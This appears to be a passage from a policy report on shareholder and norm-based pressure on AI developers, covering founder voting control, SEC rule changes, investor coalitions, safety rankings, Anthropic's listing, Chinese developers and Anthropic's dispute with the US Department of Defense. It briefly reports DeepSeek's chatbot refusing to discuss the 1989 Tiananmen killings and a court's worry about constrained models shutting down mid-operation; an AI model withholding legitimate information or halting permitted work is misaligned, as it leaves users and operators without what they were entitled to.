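The AI topics that Glass Lewis describes do not include loss of control or help with biological weapons, so the votes are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a proposal on catastrophic risk.

### What founders' votes hide

Alphabet's and Meta's founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. They own less than 20% of the companies' economic value but control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, so the reported vote results understate what other shareholders want.

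The correction assumes that the founders, who hold a fraction *f* of the votes, cast them all against a proposal. All the support then comes from the remaining 1 − *f*, so support among outside shareholders is *s* ÷ (1 − *f*), where *s* is the fraction of all votes in favour. For the audit committee proposal at Alphabet, that is 3.7% ÷ 0.471, or 7.9%.

| Proposal | Company | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
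|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Ethics of AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26.1% |
| Ethics of AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26.0% |
| Data centres and climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| Data centres and climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| One share, one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66.2% |
| One share, one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 67.6% |

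The estimates also assume, unrealistically, that every outside shareholder votes. If only 80% of the outside votes at Alphabet were cast, the founders would account for 58.4% of votes cast, and outside support for the audit committee proposal would be 8.9%. But if the founders backed a proposal, the formula would overstate outside support.

At Alphabet and Meta, about two-thirds of outside votes favoured one vote per share, but the founders blocked the change. They could block any shareholder proposal, since unanimous outside support would amount to only 47.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta. Outside votes against directors would fall short for the same reason.

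But the audit committee proposal would have lost heavily even under equal voting, so founder control does not explain its failure. More than nine-tenths of the outside votes were against it. The climate proposals also had little outside support. Support at Amazon, which has no special founder shares, was 18.4%, much higher than at the other two companies, but most of that gap disappears after the correction.

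### The regulator's withdrawal and Amazon's ballot

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must generally include a shareholder's proposal in the voting materials it sends to all shareholders. It can exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as when it concerns ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they agreed with an exclusion, and if the staff did not, the company had a strong reason to let the vote go ahead.

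On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing almost all of these requests, citing a lack of resources after a government shutdown. A company that stated it had a reasonable basis for an exclusion could still get a letter of no objection, but the staff did not check the reasons. On 14 August 2026 the staff also ended these letters and their one remaining type of review, which covered questions of state law. A company must still send the SEC and the shareholder its reasons for an exclusion at least 80 days before filing its voting materials, as BCLP's *SEC completes its exit from 14a-8 shareholder proposal debates* (2026) explains. A shareholder who disagrees can criticise the company publicly or sue.

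Companies in general did not exclude proposals at a much higher rate in 2026, but the change apparently had a large effect at Amazon:

| Amazon | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals it tried to exclude | 12 | 7 |
| Exclusions that SEC staff agreed with | 5 | No review |
| Proposals that shareholders withdrew | 3 | Not reported |
| Proposals that still went to a vote | 4 | 0 |

At the 2025 rate, only about two of the seven proposals in 2026 would have reached the ballot, and the proposals were not necessarily about AI. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026 and Meta none. They had less need to exclude proposals because their founders could defeat any of them.

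The SEC (2026) went further on 16 September, when it proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's documents would then determine whether shareholders could put a proposal on the ballot. In December, James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, was still urging investors to lobby Congress against the plan (McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*).

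SEC chairman Paul Atkins also objects that one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals that shareholders voted on in the latest season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The concentration is striking, but the success rate is a weak argument because shareholders approved 7% to 8% of all proposals that season.

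Abolishing the rule would also weaken private engagement, because a company has more reason to meet an investor who could otherwise put the same question to a public vote.

### An investor coalition with $11.3 trillion

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores companies on social issues, has organised the largest documented effort to engage technology companies on AI ethics. Its coalition began in September 2022 by asking 44 companies to publish AI principles. Within about a year and a half, 19 of them had done so for the first time. By November 2025 the coalition included 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion and 14 civil society groups. It had also begun asking companies how they put their principles into practice and whether they assessed AI's impact on human rights.

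The investors contacted 76 companies, of which 52 responded and 31 agreed to a meeting. Microsoft gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sent brief acknowledgements at most. The coalition counts an acknowledgement as a response, so it lists Alphabet and Amazon as having responded. The 68% response rate therefore overstates how many companies had a real conversation with investors.

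The investors could not get Nvidia to engage either, but they had more success with other companies in the chip industry, such as ASML and Micron. These companies matter for AI, but they do not decide whether a model is safe to release.

The World Benchmarking Alliance gives the coalition at least some of the credit for the 19 companies publishing their principles. It cites a correlation between the companies that investors approached and those that published principles, and says some companies privately confirmed that investor pressure had prompted or accelerated their decision. This is useful evidence, though companies have some incentive to flatter their shareholders.

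The timing makes the effect of the investors' campaign hard to isolate. Of 100 companies that the non-profit had tracked since 2020, 15 had AI principles in 2021 and 30 had them by early 2023. The campaign started only a few months before the end of that period, so some of the growth probably came before it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the campaign began, which gave technology companies a new reason to publish something about AI. The EU was also negotiating its AI Act.

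The coalition probably led some of the 19 companies to publish sooner, but it cannot take credit for all 19 publications. It later expanded its list from 44 companies to 81, so researchers could test its influence more fairly by checking how many of the added companies had published principles before any investor contacted them.

Principles are also the easiest thing to ask companies for, and resemble the easy improvements that American members of the UN Global Compact made. Companies have made little progress on harder requests. In 2024, 71 of the 200 companies that the non-profit assesses had AI principles, up from 52 a year earlier, but the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

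World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that none of the 200 companies provided evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI they develop, buy or use. Even Microsoft's assessment did not meet that standard. Some companies may have done one privately, but investors had been asking for published assessments for more than two years.

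### Two rankings and what they measure

Rankings can affect companies that refuse to meet investors. Meta, for instance, gave feedback to the World Benchmarking Alliance's researchers but did not respond to its investors. Companies that answered only the researchers had on average twice the revenue of those that answered only the investors, though a few very large companies account for most of the difference.

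Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scores technology and telecoms companies on what they disclose about governance, freedom of expression and privacy, using standards that draw on the UN Guiding Principles. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each frontier developer, including on its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

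| | Ranking Digital Rights | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Large platforms and telecoms operators | Frontier AI developers |
| Subject | Governance, free expression and privacy | Current harms, risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and existential safety |
| Evidence | Published policies and reports | Published material and companies' answers to a survey |
| Result | Numerical scores | Letter grades |
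| Documented response | Investors and campaigners cite it to companies, but progress has stalled | Some developers answer the survey |

Ranking Digital Rights' method is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can read the same policies. Like the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, though, it gives companies credit for what they publish. Investors and the campaign group Access Now have used its findings to press companies, and some members of the AI coalition drew on its questions. Yet its 2025 edition found that the largest technology companies had stopped improving on long-standing problems, and warned of a "ceiling of transparency".

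The AI Safety Index is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but its grades depend more on the panel's judgement. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no developer got above a D for existential safety. A developer that answers the survey evidently cares about its grade. It is much harder to find a safety measure that a developer adopted because of its grade, especially since laws and the Seoul commitments were also pushing companies to publish safety frameworks.

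Investors could make the index more effective by basing their requests on it. A fund that asked every developer to explain its grade for existential safety would at least raise a subject the 2026 resolutions left out.

### Leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its existing owners sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026), so the public bought only about 6% of it.

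Those shares carry little power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock and that only one was for sale. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and that a separate trust elects most of the directors. If the founders opposed a resolution, it could win at most 49.9% of the vote.

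The trust is a limited check on the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. If so, Anthropic's employees have more formal influence over its safety policy than a pension fund does.

This structure could also make the company safer. Shareholders might well want Anthropic to release models faster, and founders who can outvote them are free to refuse. But outsiders then depend on the judgement of the people who, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

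The first realistic opportunity for a shareholder resolution at Anthropic is probably the 2028 annual meeting, because under the present rule someone who bought $25,000 of shares in the offering must hold them for a year before filing a proposal. The SEC may abolish the rule before that meeting.

Investors have more leverage when a company needs new money. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, so it will probably have to raise more. But its need is not urgent. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the offering, and demand was strong enough for the shares to sell above the planned range of $70 to $78. A fund that had made a human rights assessment a condition of buying would have lost its place to another buyer.

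OpenAI is still private. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a listing (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November it was not planning to list before 2027. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

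Public shareholders therefore cannot yet file a resolution at OpenAI, but they can press the companies that invest in it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025, although later funding may have reduced that share. Microsoft is also the only large cloud company that has talked seriously with the investor coalition. Its shareholders could ask what due diligence it carries out on OpenAI as an investor and as a supplier of computing power. Amazon and Alphabet shareholders could ask the same about Anthropic, in which both companies have invested, but they are less likely to get an answer.

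The UN's B-Tech Project is working on guidance for investors, including those that fund private companies. In November 2025, B-Tech and the Project Liberty Institute (2025) published a paper on investors' leverage over AI companies and announced a year of consultations. The guidance would be most useful before OpenAI goes public, while large funds can still ask for equal voting rights or a board committee on catastrophic risk as a condition of buying shares. Alphabet's and Meta's outside shareholders are asking for equal votes years after those companies went public, when only the founders can grant them.

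## Chinese AI developers and norms written mostly in the West

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot AI are among China's leading AI developers. Most of the pressure on companies to follow international norms comes from outside China, from American shareholders, European courts, Western campaign groups and the National Contact Points of OECD countries. A norm can therefore apply to a Chinese developer even when hardly anyone can press the company to follow it.

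### Which norms reach Chinese developers

The UN Guiding Principles apply to all six companies. Ruggie wrote them for every business, "regardless of their size, sector, location, ownership and structure", so state ownership does not exempt a company.

China also took part in endorsing the Principles. It was a member of the Human Rights Council until 2012, according to the United Nations' *Election (13 May 2010)*, and the Council adopted *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011) without a vote. China could have asked for a vote or spoken against the text. It did not sponsor the resolution, but in a statement the month it was adopted, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Chinese government supported the Principles and said that states and companies should "collaborate and shoulder their respective responsibility".

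The resolution also had support from outside the West. UN Geneva's *Council Establishes Working Group on Human Rights and Transnational Corporations* (2011) lists India, Nigeria, Norway, Russia and Argentina as its main backers. Ecuador objected that the Principles were not binding. Britain co-sponsored the resolution but denied that states have a general duty to protect under international law.

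Because China has not adhered to the OECD Guidelines, a complaint against a Chinese developer depends on whether it operates in a country that has. Alibaba, for example, runs cloud data centres in Germany. If a developer has no European office, complainants would have to argue that serving German users over the internet counts as operating in Germany. If a German firm runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, complainants might do better to file against that firm, provided it is a multinational.

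The other schemes cover only companies that sign up. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed by February 2025. Companies can be ranked without their consent, but a ranking's influence depends on whether the company cares about its grade. In the AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were clearly ahead of the other five companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and xAI).

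| Norm | Chinese developers covered | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | All | A responsibility to prevent and remedy harm, with no office to enforce it |
| OECD Guidelines | Those operating in an adhering country | A possible complaint to that country's office |
| UN Global Compact | Those that join | A yearly report, with no principle on model safety |
| Seoul commitments | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | A promised safety framework, which none of the three had published by December 2025 |
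| Hiroshima reporting | None of the main developers had reported by November 2026 | None |

### How China has received the Principles

Chinese industry bodies began citing the Principles in late 2012, when an electronics standards association became the first in China to refer to them explicitly in its guidance, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The University of Oslo reports that human rights institutes at three Chinese universities have also organised a forum on corporate human rights policy with the national textile federation. More than 40 scholars and experts attended.

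The Chinese government has promoted the Principles mainly for business abroad. Its human rights action plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged companies to follow them and carry out due diligence in foreign trade and investment. In a submission to the UN, Amnesty International objected that Chinese law neither mentioned the Principles nor required human rights due diligence at home or overseas, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Summary of Stakeholders’ submissions on China*.

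The government's 2011 statement also differs from the Principles in emphasis. Ruggie made a company's responsibility independent of what its government does, whereas the statement's word "collaborate" suggests that the company and the state are on the same side. This difference matters a great deal when the state itself wants something that would harm people, but little in a case like child labour in a foreign mine, which the company and the state would both like to avoid.

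### The mineral guidelines of 2015

Mining is the best precedent for a Chinese industry adopting these norms. In 2010 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies listed in the United States to report on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups profited from the trade. Much of this metal passed through Chinese smelters, so foreign electronics brands began questioning their Chinese suppliers.

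In October 2014 the chamber of commerce for Chinese metal and mineral traders, known as CCCMC, issued guidelines for mining companies that invest abroad. Companies were to observe the UN Guiding Principles throughout a project and avoid minerals that had helped fund conflict. The clause on conflict minerals did not explain how to avoid them, so the chamber signed a memorandum with the OECD to develop a method, as CCCMC's *Chinese Due Diligence Guidelines for Responsible Mineral Supply Chains* recounts. The campaign group Global Witness helped with the draft, which was open for public consultation for a month. The chamber and the OECD launched the resulting guidelines in Beijing in December 2015, according to the OECD's *2015 International Workshop on Responsible Mineral Supply Chains*.

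The guidelines follow the OECD's five steps: set up management systems, identify risks, respond to them, arrange independent audits at key points in the supply chain, and report publicly. They also appear to cover more than the OECD's guidance, which is about conflict-affected and high-risk areas. According to Asia Society's *Chinese Due Diligence Guidelines for Responsible Mineral Supply Chains*, the Chinese version has one category for conflict and serious abuses in such areas and another for other risks, including serious misconduct.

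The chamber probably had a commercial motive. MMTA's *Conflict Minerals*, a note from a metals trade association, points out that manufacturers worldwide use components from China and that the guidelines allow for mutual recognition with existing international schemes. A Chinese smelter could hope to satisfy all its foreign customers with a single audit. It also mattered that a Chinese chamber wrote the guidelines, because Chinese companies could follow them without appearing to submit to foreign rules.

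Foreign buyers also drove the most visible follow-up. In January 2016 Amnesty International traced cobalt dug by Congolese children through a Chinese refiner to the battery suppliers of famous brands. Later that year the chamber started the Responsible Cobalt Initiative with OECD support, and Apple, HP and Sony joined. Chinese companies selling to such brands therefore had reason to take part, but this is not evidence that the mines became safer or that companies selling only within China changed anything.

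### Does AI have a comparable buyer?

A foreign buyer of Chinese AI has much less leverage than Apple has over a cobalt refiner. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so a company in Munich that stops using one takes no revenue from the developer, which may not know the company used it. Paying customers of a hosted service have more influence, but Chinese developers also have a huge market at home.

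Large cloud providers are the nearest equivalent. In early 2025 Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's models to their customers. They could require evidence of tests for dangerous capabilities before listing a Chinese model, and a developer that wants its models to spread has some reason to agree. But providers can also host published weights without asking the developer, so the developer can ignore the request.

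In the mineral case, a law led foreign brands to ask their questions, and the EU's AI Act could have a similar effect. It applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. European companies that build on a Chinese model will need technical information from its developer, so many may request it at the same time. A Chinese industry body could then write a single testing standard that satisfies both the EU and its own members, much as the chamber did for smelters.

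Inspection would be harder to copy, since a model's safety is much harder to check than a smelter's purchase records.

### China's own commitments for AI companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the signatories, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Baidu and Huawei. The AI Industry Alliance, which organised the commitments, works under the guidance of China's industry ministry.

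The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese developers before their summit, with little success. Yet the Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul one, sometimes word for word, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. Singer sees a familiar pattern in which China first launches a domestic version of an idea and then joins the international one. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. The mineral guidelines were also a Chinese document based on a foreign method.

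| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and structures for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Data and infrastructure security | Less detailed | More comprehensive |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | Appropriate safety measures |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | None |
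| Promise not to develop or deploy beyond them | Yes | None |

The provision on open-source models fills a gap, but the Chinese text lacks the parts of the Seoul commitments that matter most for catastrophic risk. Singer suggests that the government wanted to signal support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that including stopping points would have looked too restrictive.

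The difference is smaller in practice, since Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Chinese commitments may also become law more readily. Singer reports that recommendations and a voluntary pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, a promise to test models could become a legal duty for every developer in China, including those that never signed.

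The alliance's parent institute and its partners restated the commitments in 2025 under a new national body for AI safety. AI Frontiers describes the changes as slight, with a little more emphasis on international cooperation. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more significant text, a risk management framework. It has "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warning, and it covers loss of control. The framework shows that Chinese experts can write the missing thresholds, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to them.

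### When a government's demands conflict with human rights

Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should obey the law and respect human rights wherever it operates. If the two conflict, it should "seek ways to honour" human rights principles. According to the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, the company should respect those principles as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its effort. It should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking the law.

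BIICL, a British institute for international law, says a company in this position can comply in a less harmful way, challenge the law in court, delay, openly refuse ("responsible non-compliance") or leave the country.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and its 2023 rules require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings. A Chinese developer has little chance of defeating either law in court and cannot easily leave China, and open refusal could be dangerous for its staff.

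Complying in less harmful ways is more realistic. The developer could tell users that it has withheld an answer instead of giving them a false one. It could limit political filtering to its service in China, since the 2023 rules do not cover services offered only abroad. Those rules therefore do not justify censoring answers for users in Kenya. The developer could also store fewer conversations and let foreign customers run the model on their own servers, which would limit what intelligence agencies could demand. It would have difficulty proving any of this if the law forbids it to disclose official requests.

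American law can conflict with human rights too. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) cites a US surveillance law that targets foreigners but allows the government to collect large amounts of Americans' data without a warrant. A US developer that receives a lawful order for its users' data faces much the same choice as a Chinese developer, although it has a better chance of contesting the order.

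### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the American developer Anthropic refused a demand from its own government. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, explains that Anthropic's military contracts had never included the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted both exceptions removed.

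Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept a similar term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

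The government's position had some merit. According to DW, a department spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Elected governments also have a better claim than company executives to decide how an army fights. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department but argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also complained that the department's new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on these two uses.

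Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, and blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from dealing with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic petitioned for review on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

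Principle 23 fits this dispute only partly, because no law required Anthropic to permit every lawful use. The department wanted that permission as a contract term, and a company can legally decline a contract. Amodei reported that the government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the safeguards' removal. Carrying out that threat would have created a true conflict of requirements. Even without one, the Principles support refusing, because a supplier should try to prevent harm linked to its products, and contract terms are one of its main sources of leverage. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies made a similar point in a court brief, calling developers' restrictions a "vital safeguard" where public law is absent.

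Anthropic's limits were narrower than human rights norms would suggest. They protected Americans from mass surveillance, but Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, even though foreigners also have a right to privacy. He refused to support fully autonomous weapons largely because he considered current models unreliable, and he left open the possibility that such weapons might one day be needed. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), praised the company's stand but urged it to adopt a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles, so that its limits would not depend on its chief executive's values. The institute also wanted the company to explain how the military had used Claude in the war with Iran.

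Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which 137 organisations signed, goes much further. It calls on companies not to sell AI for military targeting at all, and not to sell it for other military decisions until real human control and accountability are possible. These restrictions would have ruled out much of the work Anthropic was already doing, including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

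The dispute also shows that refusing can be expensive and may achieve little when one company does it alone. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could absorb the loss because most of its customers were elsewhere, and it still raised money on the stock market in November. But the department quickly found another supplier in OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful use" and then, after a backlash, added its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

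Chinese developers could hardly use the same methods. Anthropic published its refusal, sued its government and won one of two rulings, all while staying in business. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a security demand from the Chinese government, though a quiet refusal might never become public. Still, independent courts do not guarantee protection. The Washington ruling shows that they may accept a developer's safety limits as a reason to exclude it.

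Governments sometimes help their companies resist demands from foreign states. Norway's action plan on business and human rights, for instance, invites companies to contact Norwegian embassies when a host government's demands conflict with international guidelines. A company can't get this kind of help from its embassies when the demand comes from its own government.
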